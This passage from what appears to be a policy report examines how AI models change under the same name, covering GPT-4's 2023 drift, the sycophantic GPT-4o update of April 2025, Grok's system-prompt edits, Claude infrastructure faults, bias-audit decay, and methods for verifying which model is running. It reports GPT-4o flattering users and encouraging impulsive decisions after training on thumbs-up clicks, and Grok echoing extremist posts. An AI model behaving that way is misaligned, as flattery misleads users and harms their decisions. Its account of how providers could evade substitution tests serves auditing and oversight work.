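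## Model updates that change behaviour under the same name

The hypothetical agency's approval went out of date when the provider loosened a filter but kept the model's identifier. Real providers also make such changes, and they can alter more than filters.

A model's behaviour can change under the same name for four main reasons. The provider can train new weights, edit the system prompt, or alter the filters, settings or routing around the model. A fault in the systems that run the model can also change its behaviour unintentionally. New weights can change what the model is able to do, while the other causes mostly change how it uses its abilities and how much of them users can access.

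### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. The researchers gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they could compare directly because OpenAI offered them as dated snapshots. An organisation that had approved "GPT-4" without a date would have approved both versions of GPT-4.

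In one test, GPT-4 had to identify whether numbers were prime. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of them in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University noticed that a model could get full marks on this test by always answering "yes", because every number in it was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they describe repeating the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the guess had changed.

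Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed test GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version's 84% looks inconsistent with the critics' result because the critics used harder composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor and many are even or end in 5. The March version could therefore handle easy cases, at least when it wrote out its reasoning.

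In June the model stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt told it to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Asking for the steps had raised its score by 24 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June.

GPT-4 also became better at questions that require combining several facts, and less willing to answer sensitive questions. Its programming score fell partly because the June version put extra text around its code, which counted as a failure in the test even if the code was correct.

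### Why lost behaviour is different from lost ability

In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that there was no evidence the model had lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. The need for different prompts can still break existing software, and it affects which old test results still count for a capability gate.

"AI as Normal Technology" explains that a chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, and that the cheaper fine-tuning afterwards can bring them out or suppress them. If an update only repeats the fine-tuning, the model should stay on the same side of a capability threshold, provided the original tests drew out its full ability. Earlier test results for its safeguards are less likely to hold, because fine-tuning can weaken its refusals.

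A new test could also mislead if it failed to show the model's full ability. If the rules had limited this arithmetic skill, the June version would have scored close to chance with the original prompt and been judged below the limit, although a better prompt might have raised its score considerably.

The argument has become weaker since 2023 because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning after pre-training to make models better at mathematics and programming. Later training can therefore add ability as well as reveal it. An operator who learns only that the provider has retrained a model can't assume its capabilities are the same.

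### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, all under the same name. After the update of 25 April 2025, the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The company trained the new version with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked useful alone, but together had weakened the main score that limited flattery.

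Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company gave the good test results and user trial more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

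The user trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it had also used in training. Flattery can win approval in both, so a good trial result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

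OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A customer with GPT-4o on its allowlist would have had no reason to review the model again. A capability threshold would not have caught the change either, because flattery isn't one of the dangerous abilities these thresholds cover.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. The last promise will be hard to keep, because it means holding back a product with good test results when a few colleagues dislike it, and those colleagues will sometimes be wrong.

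### Grok's system prompt

xAI changed its chatbot Grok several times in 2025, mostly by editing the system prompt, which takes little time or money and leaves the weights unchanged.

In February, users found that xAI had told Grok not to name Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised edit, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised stricter reviews, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its system prompts.

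Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. PolitiFact reported that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Late on 7 July, a code change elsewhere in the system restored some old instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, and Grok began to echo extremist posts. The change was live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

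Anyone could have read the published prompt and worried about the "politically incorrect" line. But the old instructions reached Grok through other code, so a reader of that prompt might not have known Grok was following them.

The New York Times measured the effect of the system prompt alone on Grok's political answers. Its reporters put 41 questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates to the prompt had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved about a third of the answers to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

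This is good evidence that a few sentences of instructions can change a model's answers on a range of subjects, although the test used only forty-one questions and the reconstruction may not match exactly what users saw that day. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions answered the same questions much more neutrally.

Changes to the system prompt don't explain every change in a model's behaviour. In April 2025 Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the system prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control, but did not establish which.

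### Faults and settings in the systems that run a model

A model can give worse answers because of the computers it runs on, even with the same weights and prompt. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own software. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's report. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on the servers with Google chips corrupted some answers from three models. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into chip instructions, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

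According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the routing error lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and users' reports helped the company find the faults. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

A test can miss a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 70% when the request goes to the wrong server. If that happens to 16% of requests, the overall score falls to 86.8%. An operator who asked 400 questions before the fault and a different 400 during it usually could not tell this drop from chance. In most hours, the fault affected a smaller share of requests.

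Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand and that these drops in quality were accidental. The models' names and weights stayed the same, so neither an allowlist nor a hash of the weights would have revealed the drops.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

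- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a feature to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so the model became forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

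Only the second change was a bug. Anthropic made the other two on purpose, and explained the first to users in the product at the time. It had tested the instruction about length for several weeks without seeing a drop, and found one only when it ran a wider set of tests. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback.

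None of this affected the API. An agency that approved a Claude model for programming after testing it through the API could have repeated its tests every day that spring and seen nothing wrong, while its staff were using a worse product under the same model name.

Providers also published dated notices of two such changes in 2026. On 1 July Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. On 8 October Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so an allowlist that includes the old name now admits a different model. Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Google disclosed the switch in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

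### The same investment test over 13 months

Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, wanted to find out how long a fairness audit of a model stays accurate. New York City law requires employers to get such an audit, known as a bias audit, of the AI tools they use in hiring, and accepts the result for up to a year.

In Facchini's test, the model plays an investor. It reads a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. Each name suggests a gender and one of six origins, and the university is either an elite one, such as Harvard, or a less prestigious one in the same country. This gives 216 profiles. The model sees each one 25 times, so one run takes 5,400 calls.

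Facchini ran four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. Five weeks later, six models each judged six different pitches. That makes 46 runs and 248,400 calls.

By the second round, three of the first four models were no longer available in the same way:

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
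| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months |
| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn from the service used in the test on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |

The promised notice ranged from nothing to six months. Anthropic, whose models joined the test in the second round, promises 60 days. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company cited neither. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

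An organisation relying on a year-old audit would probably have had to move to a model the audit did not cover. The exception was gpt-4.1, which OpenAI still served under its dated snapshot name, but its results had changed.

Facchini measured each bias as the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the typical spread of the amounts. On this scale, gpt-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. Its 0.30 preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. The penalty for studying in Britain instead of the United States shrank by 79%, and the penalty for studying in China shrank by 60%.

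Taken together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). But no single change passed the strictest test, which accounts for the study using only 36 founder names and looking at nine effects at once. The evidence for an overall change is therefore stronger than the evidence for any individual change.

The preference for elite universities persisted in the newer models. It appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and Facchini found statistical support for it in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round. All three exceptions involved OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, since an elite degree may be evidence about a founder's prospects.

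The bias towards elite graduates could change form between versions, though. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement. The 2025 finding that such models favour elite graduates still held a year later, but an agency whose rule set a numerical limit on the bias could not have relied on the 2025 figures.

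### What could have changed gpt-4.1

Facchini does not know why gpt-4.1's results changed. The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't be the cause. OpenAI acknowledges that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but Facchini found no document linking such a change to these results. The company could also have served a different model under the same name. The 2025 run did not record which model answered, so the only evidence that it was gpt-4.1 is the code that sent the requests.

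Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the change. The elite preference in gpt-4.1 barely moved over the five weeks between the second and third rounds, from 0.37 to 0.38, which suggests that the larger change over the year was real. But Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks. The figure for gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already moved almost as much between the two halves of a single run, so Facchini attributes its drop to instability. With only one repeat of each model, the study can't show how much variation is normal.

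Some comparisons between old and new models are also less reliable than they look. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day, and the difference in their elite preference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Facchini developed the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data, and the study covers only one kind of decision.

These doubts matter more for explaining the change than for deciding whether to trust an old audit. The 2025 result was either out of date, if OpenAI changed something, or less precise than it first seemed, if the model varies that much between runs. An auditor could start to distinguish the two by running the test several times at the outset, to measure how much the results vary before the provider has had time to change much.

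## Version pinning and proof of which model is running

An operator can keep a provider's next release from replacing an approved model by pinning the version, which means calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. For example, the alias gpt-5 refers to whichever snapshot OpenAI has assigned to it, while gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to the version dated 7 August 2025. If OpenAI moves the alias to a newer snapshot, a program that calls gpt-5 starts using a different model without any change to its code. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists a missing pin among nine poor practices in software that calls language models.

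### What a pin fixes

Pinning a model version fixes its weights, provided the company keeps its promise not to change them. It doesn't fix the filters around the model, and it may not fix the precision of the stored weights. A provider can save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, a technique called quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits.

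Quantization can change a model's performance a lot or hardly at all. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several open models with their 8-bit versions. Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored about 35.6% in both versions.

The problem is greatest for open-weight models, because many companies host the same model under the same name. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model. Together AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. Groq offered the same weights without stating their precision.

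The software that runs a model also affects its output. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosted services and to their own copies of the same models, using the setting that always picks the most likely next word. The answers never matched exactly. Pinning a version therefore can't guarantee identical answers, even when the weights are the same and nobody has done anything wrong.

A pin also stops working when the provider retires the model, after a notice period that varies between companies. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 10 December 2026, according to a notice quoted in *Clarification needed*, a post on the company's developer forum. The customer who wrote the post had pinned a smaller GPT-5 model and couldn't tell from the notice whether the undated alias would survive. Aliases can be retired too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 1 December 2026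 for chatgpt-image-latest.

A model's retirement date can also depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model for another 143 days, as Abraham and Bucknall noted. An approval that names a snapshot should therefore also name the host.

### Ten models called deepseek-chat

The model behind an alias can change often. Between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek put ten documented releases, from V2-0517 to V3.2, behind the alias deepseek-chat. New releases came about every two months on average, and two came only a week apart. An agency that approved deepseek-chat for all of 2025 would have approved six different models.

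Some of the changes were large. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the March 2025 release raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 39.6 to 59.4. The company announced each release with a version and a date, so these were not silent updates as Abraham and Bucknall define them. But customers had to read the log to learn that the model had changed, because the alias in their programs stayed the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek redirected the alias to a new model, V4-Flash, and announced that the alias would stop working in July.

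Customers who switched to the more specific name deepseek-v4-flash did not get a fixed model either. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the model behind that name with a retrained version. On 10 September it retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek reported a score of 76.7 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, for the July version and 88.1 for V4.1 Flash. If an agency had set a limit of 80 on that benchmark and approved the name in July, the same name would have led to a model well over the limit six weeks later.

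With some aliases, customers at least know that the version can change. OpenAI describes chat-latest as pointing to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, and its changelog for the first half of 2026 shows the latest move in June. Other names are harder to interpret. The list of "all available snapshots and aliases" on OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* has only one entry, gpt-6-astra, and a customer can't tell from the list whether that name will always mean the same version.

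### From the evaluation to the running model

Even perfect version pinning would be of limited use if nobody knew which snapshot the safety tests had covered. Abraham and Bucknall tried to find this out from public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, plus four more for hosting companies. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and to the seven hosts.

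| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match the running model to its published evaluation | 0 |

The companies publish a lot about safety, but outsiders can't connect this information to the model they are using. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, whereas OpenAI's API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which dated snapshot produced the results.

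Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This approach is sensible because it makes underestimating the danger less likely, but it means that some results don't describe the model on sale.

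Matching is even harder for chatbots, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. This matters more for the overall scores, which ranged from 8 to 23 out of 37, than for the questions on which every company scored zero, because the researchers searched for a counterexample to each zero finding, and a single one would have refuted it. The scorecard also measures only what companies disclose, so a company may keep excellent internal records of which model it tested and still score badly.

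### Testing whether two models are the same

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only their family name and developer, and that questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A provider can also write a system prompt that tells the model to claim to be a different one.

A better method is to compare many answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from a commercial service, then tested whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. They used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Write *P* for the reference and *Q* for the service, *x* and *x*′ for two answers from the reference, *y* and *y*′ for two from the service, and *k* for the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. With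 E for the average over many pairs, the measure is:

> MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the two models are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. The MMD tends to increase as the models differ more.

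For example, the reference might answer a prompt "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

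A tester has only samples, though, and even two samples from the same model will differ a little. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester can mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two groups, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this many times. With 10 answers from each source, split 8 to 2 and 6 to 4, about 63% of random divisions would give a difference at least as large, so the result would not be good evidence that the models differ. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than 0.5% would.

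In the real test, Gao and colleagues pooled results from 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers each, and set the false alarm rate at 5%. The altered models either ran at lower precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The median detection rate across these alterations was 77.4%, but the test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the reference about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

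A failed test doesn't show that a company cheated. The company may have quantized the model or set up the software differently, and the difference may not matter to users. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper disclosed this and stated that, before publication, the researchers had not shared the work with Together or any other company they tested.

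For closed models such as GPT-5, outsiders have no published weights to use as a reference, so they can only compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. An agency could use this comparison to check whether a model had changed since its approval, but not whether it was the evaluated model in the first place.

A dishonest provider can hide a model substitution by making it for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent 20% of requests to a quantized model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also send only those to the right model.

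### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to make such tests cheaper and harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester ranks that answer among many from an authentic copy of the model on their own computer. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The requests look like ordinary use, so a provider would find it harder to treat them differently.

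The cheapest method uses log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities. They estimated that checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The log probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

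Researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the suspected changes were real, and the providers they asked either didn't reply or wouldn't give details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the log probabilities it needs.

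*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduced a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. The method uses short prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model keeps giving the same word. Suppose a tester tries five such prompts three times each. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same word all three times on any one prompt, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so on all five.

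The researchers monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per service per year.

Frequent checks need a strict standard of proof. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the results stayed on one side of a limit for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more.

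Differences between honest providers can also cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by looking for individual answers that would be very surprising from the claimed model. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few that stand out. *API-TAIL* reports a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the tests by Gao and Zhu, adjusted to tolerate the same honest differences, never detected a 10% substitution in the main comparisons.

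But the new method never detected the substitution in one setting, where an older Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, answered 10% of requests in place of its successor. This substitution is realistic because the two models were the same size and from the same family. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official API, so it doesn't need the weights. It uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

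Most of these methods examine text, but an agent can cause harm through its choice of actions. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore applies the MMD to the tools a model chooses. This is closer to what an operator of agents needs to know, although a change in tool use doesn't show whether the new behaviour is dangerous.

### Hashes and hardware attestation

A hash identifies the model file itself, as it does for ordinary software, whereas all the tests so far rely on the model's answers. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each version of a model with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest method they found, because an evaluator can record the hash and later check that the service still offers an identical version.

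Displaying the model file's hash is an improvement on a name such as deepseek-chat, but the host still supplies the hash. A host could run one file, display the hash of another and pass the check, so the customer still has to trust the host.

Hardware attestation is meant to remove most of the need to trust the provider. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The chip calculates a hash of what the provider has loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer controls. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If the evaluators published the hash of the model they tested, a customer could confirm that the same model was running without seeing the weights.

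The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever published the expected hash. Cai and colleagues point out that the software running the model should also be open source, so that outsiders can check what it does with the weights. Attestation proves which model is running but doesn't show whether that model is safe. It also covers only what is inside the protected environment, so a filter or router elsewhere could change without affecting the attestation result.

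The slowdown from attestation appears manageable. In a test by Cai and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia chip, attestation reduced output by less than 3% when the service handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. The largest models run on many chips, so these figures may not apply to them.

Cryptographers have also developed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, with no need to trust the hardware. But one such system was far too slow for a chatbot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues noted in 2025 that it took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

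| Evidence | What it can show | Whom the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot name | Which version the provider says it is running | The provider |
| Comparison with published weights | Whether the answers differ from those of the claimed model | The provider not to treat test requests differently |
| Comparison with earlier answers | Whether the service has changed since then | The same, and whoever identified the model at the start |
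| Hash displayed by a host | Which file the host says it is running | The host |
| Hardware attestation | Which model and software are in the protected environment | The chip's manufacturer and the publisher of the expected hash |

Attestation gives the strongest evidence of which hosted model is running, but customers can't add it. They can run the comparison tests without the provider's help, although they may need its permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that banned benchmarking or could be read as banning it. Cohere's terms were the most explicit, although it had one of the highest scores for disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Until that protection exists, an agency that plans to monitor an approved model should have its contract include the right to do so.

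## When a changed model needs a new approval

An operator who learns that a model has changed must decide whether the old approval still covers it. A re-approval trigger is a stated kind or size of change that suspends an approval until someone reviews the system again. A trigger that is too sensitive wastes reviewers' time on trivial system prompt edits, while one that is too loose lets an approval cover a system nobody has reviewed.

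### Planned and unplanned changes

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against requirements on accuracy, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it. After a 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

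A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This can include changes outside the model. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes to human oversight and cybersecurity among those that may require a new assessment. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), changing the operating system or software architecture can legally make the modified system a new one.

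How much a provider can change later without a new approval depends on what it wrote in the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the vendor updates the underlying language model and the accuracy changes significantly, whether the change is substantial depends on what the vendor anticipated. It is also unclear whether the retailer makes a substantial modification by lowering the cut-off for its shortlist, which could change the system's risks without new code or training. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

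The provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, it also carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but these were still in preparation in June 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the guidelines would need to clarify whether a provider has "foreseen" a change if its system keeps learning within known limits but in an unpredictable direction.

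The FDA has a more detailed way of approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan with its submission for a new medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what results they must achieve. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. If a change fails the plan's tests, the FDA recommends in non-binding guidance that the manufacturer record the failure and not implement the change.

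Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a scan-reading tool every year and release the new version without another submission if it finds at least 92% of the tumours in an agreed set of scans. A version that finds only 90% could not be released this way, and using the tool on a different organ would be outside the plan.

Such a plan can miss faults that its tests don't measure, including effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to watch for patients getting worse afterward. The second system sets its alarm levels using the first one's risk scores. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings although nobody has changed it.

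A change plan also requires the provider to know in advance what the system is for and what a bad result would look like. That is realistic for a tool that reads scans but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for thousands of tasks. CERRE notes that such a chatbot also generally has no initial conformity assessment to compare a new version with.

### One third of the original compute

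The EU's numerical test for modified general-purpose models determines who counts as the provider, not whether the model needs a new approval. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has a provider's legal duties, but its paperwork only has to cover the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case still needs its own assessment.

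Few companies come near this limit. If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute means about a third of the training tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use one five-thousandth of that.

A small amount of training can make a model more dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* refers to the "likely ease" of removing safeguards through fine-tuning. The European Commission says few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

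If the modifying company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for models with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that lowers the limit from 10²⁶ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a factor of 30. The limit can therefore depend on whether the original provider discloses its training compute.

The test also doesn't apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model, so a provider could retrain a released model with any amount of compute without creating a new one under the guidelines. It would still have to keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously.

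The one-third test determines who is responsible for a modified model. It would make a poor trigger for re-approval because editing a system prompt or loosening a filter's settings uses no training compute. An operator who relied on it would have missed the prompt edits that changed Grok's answers in 2025.

### A software number for vehicles

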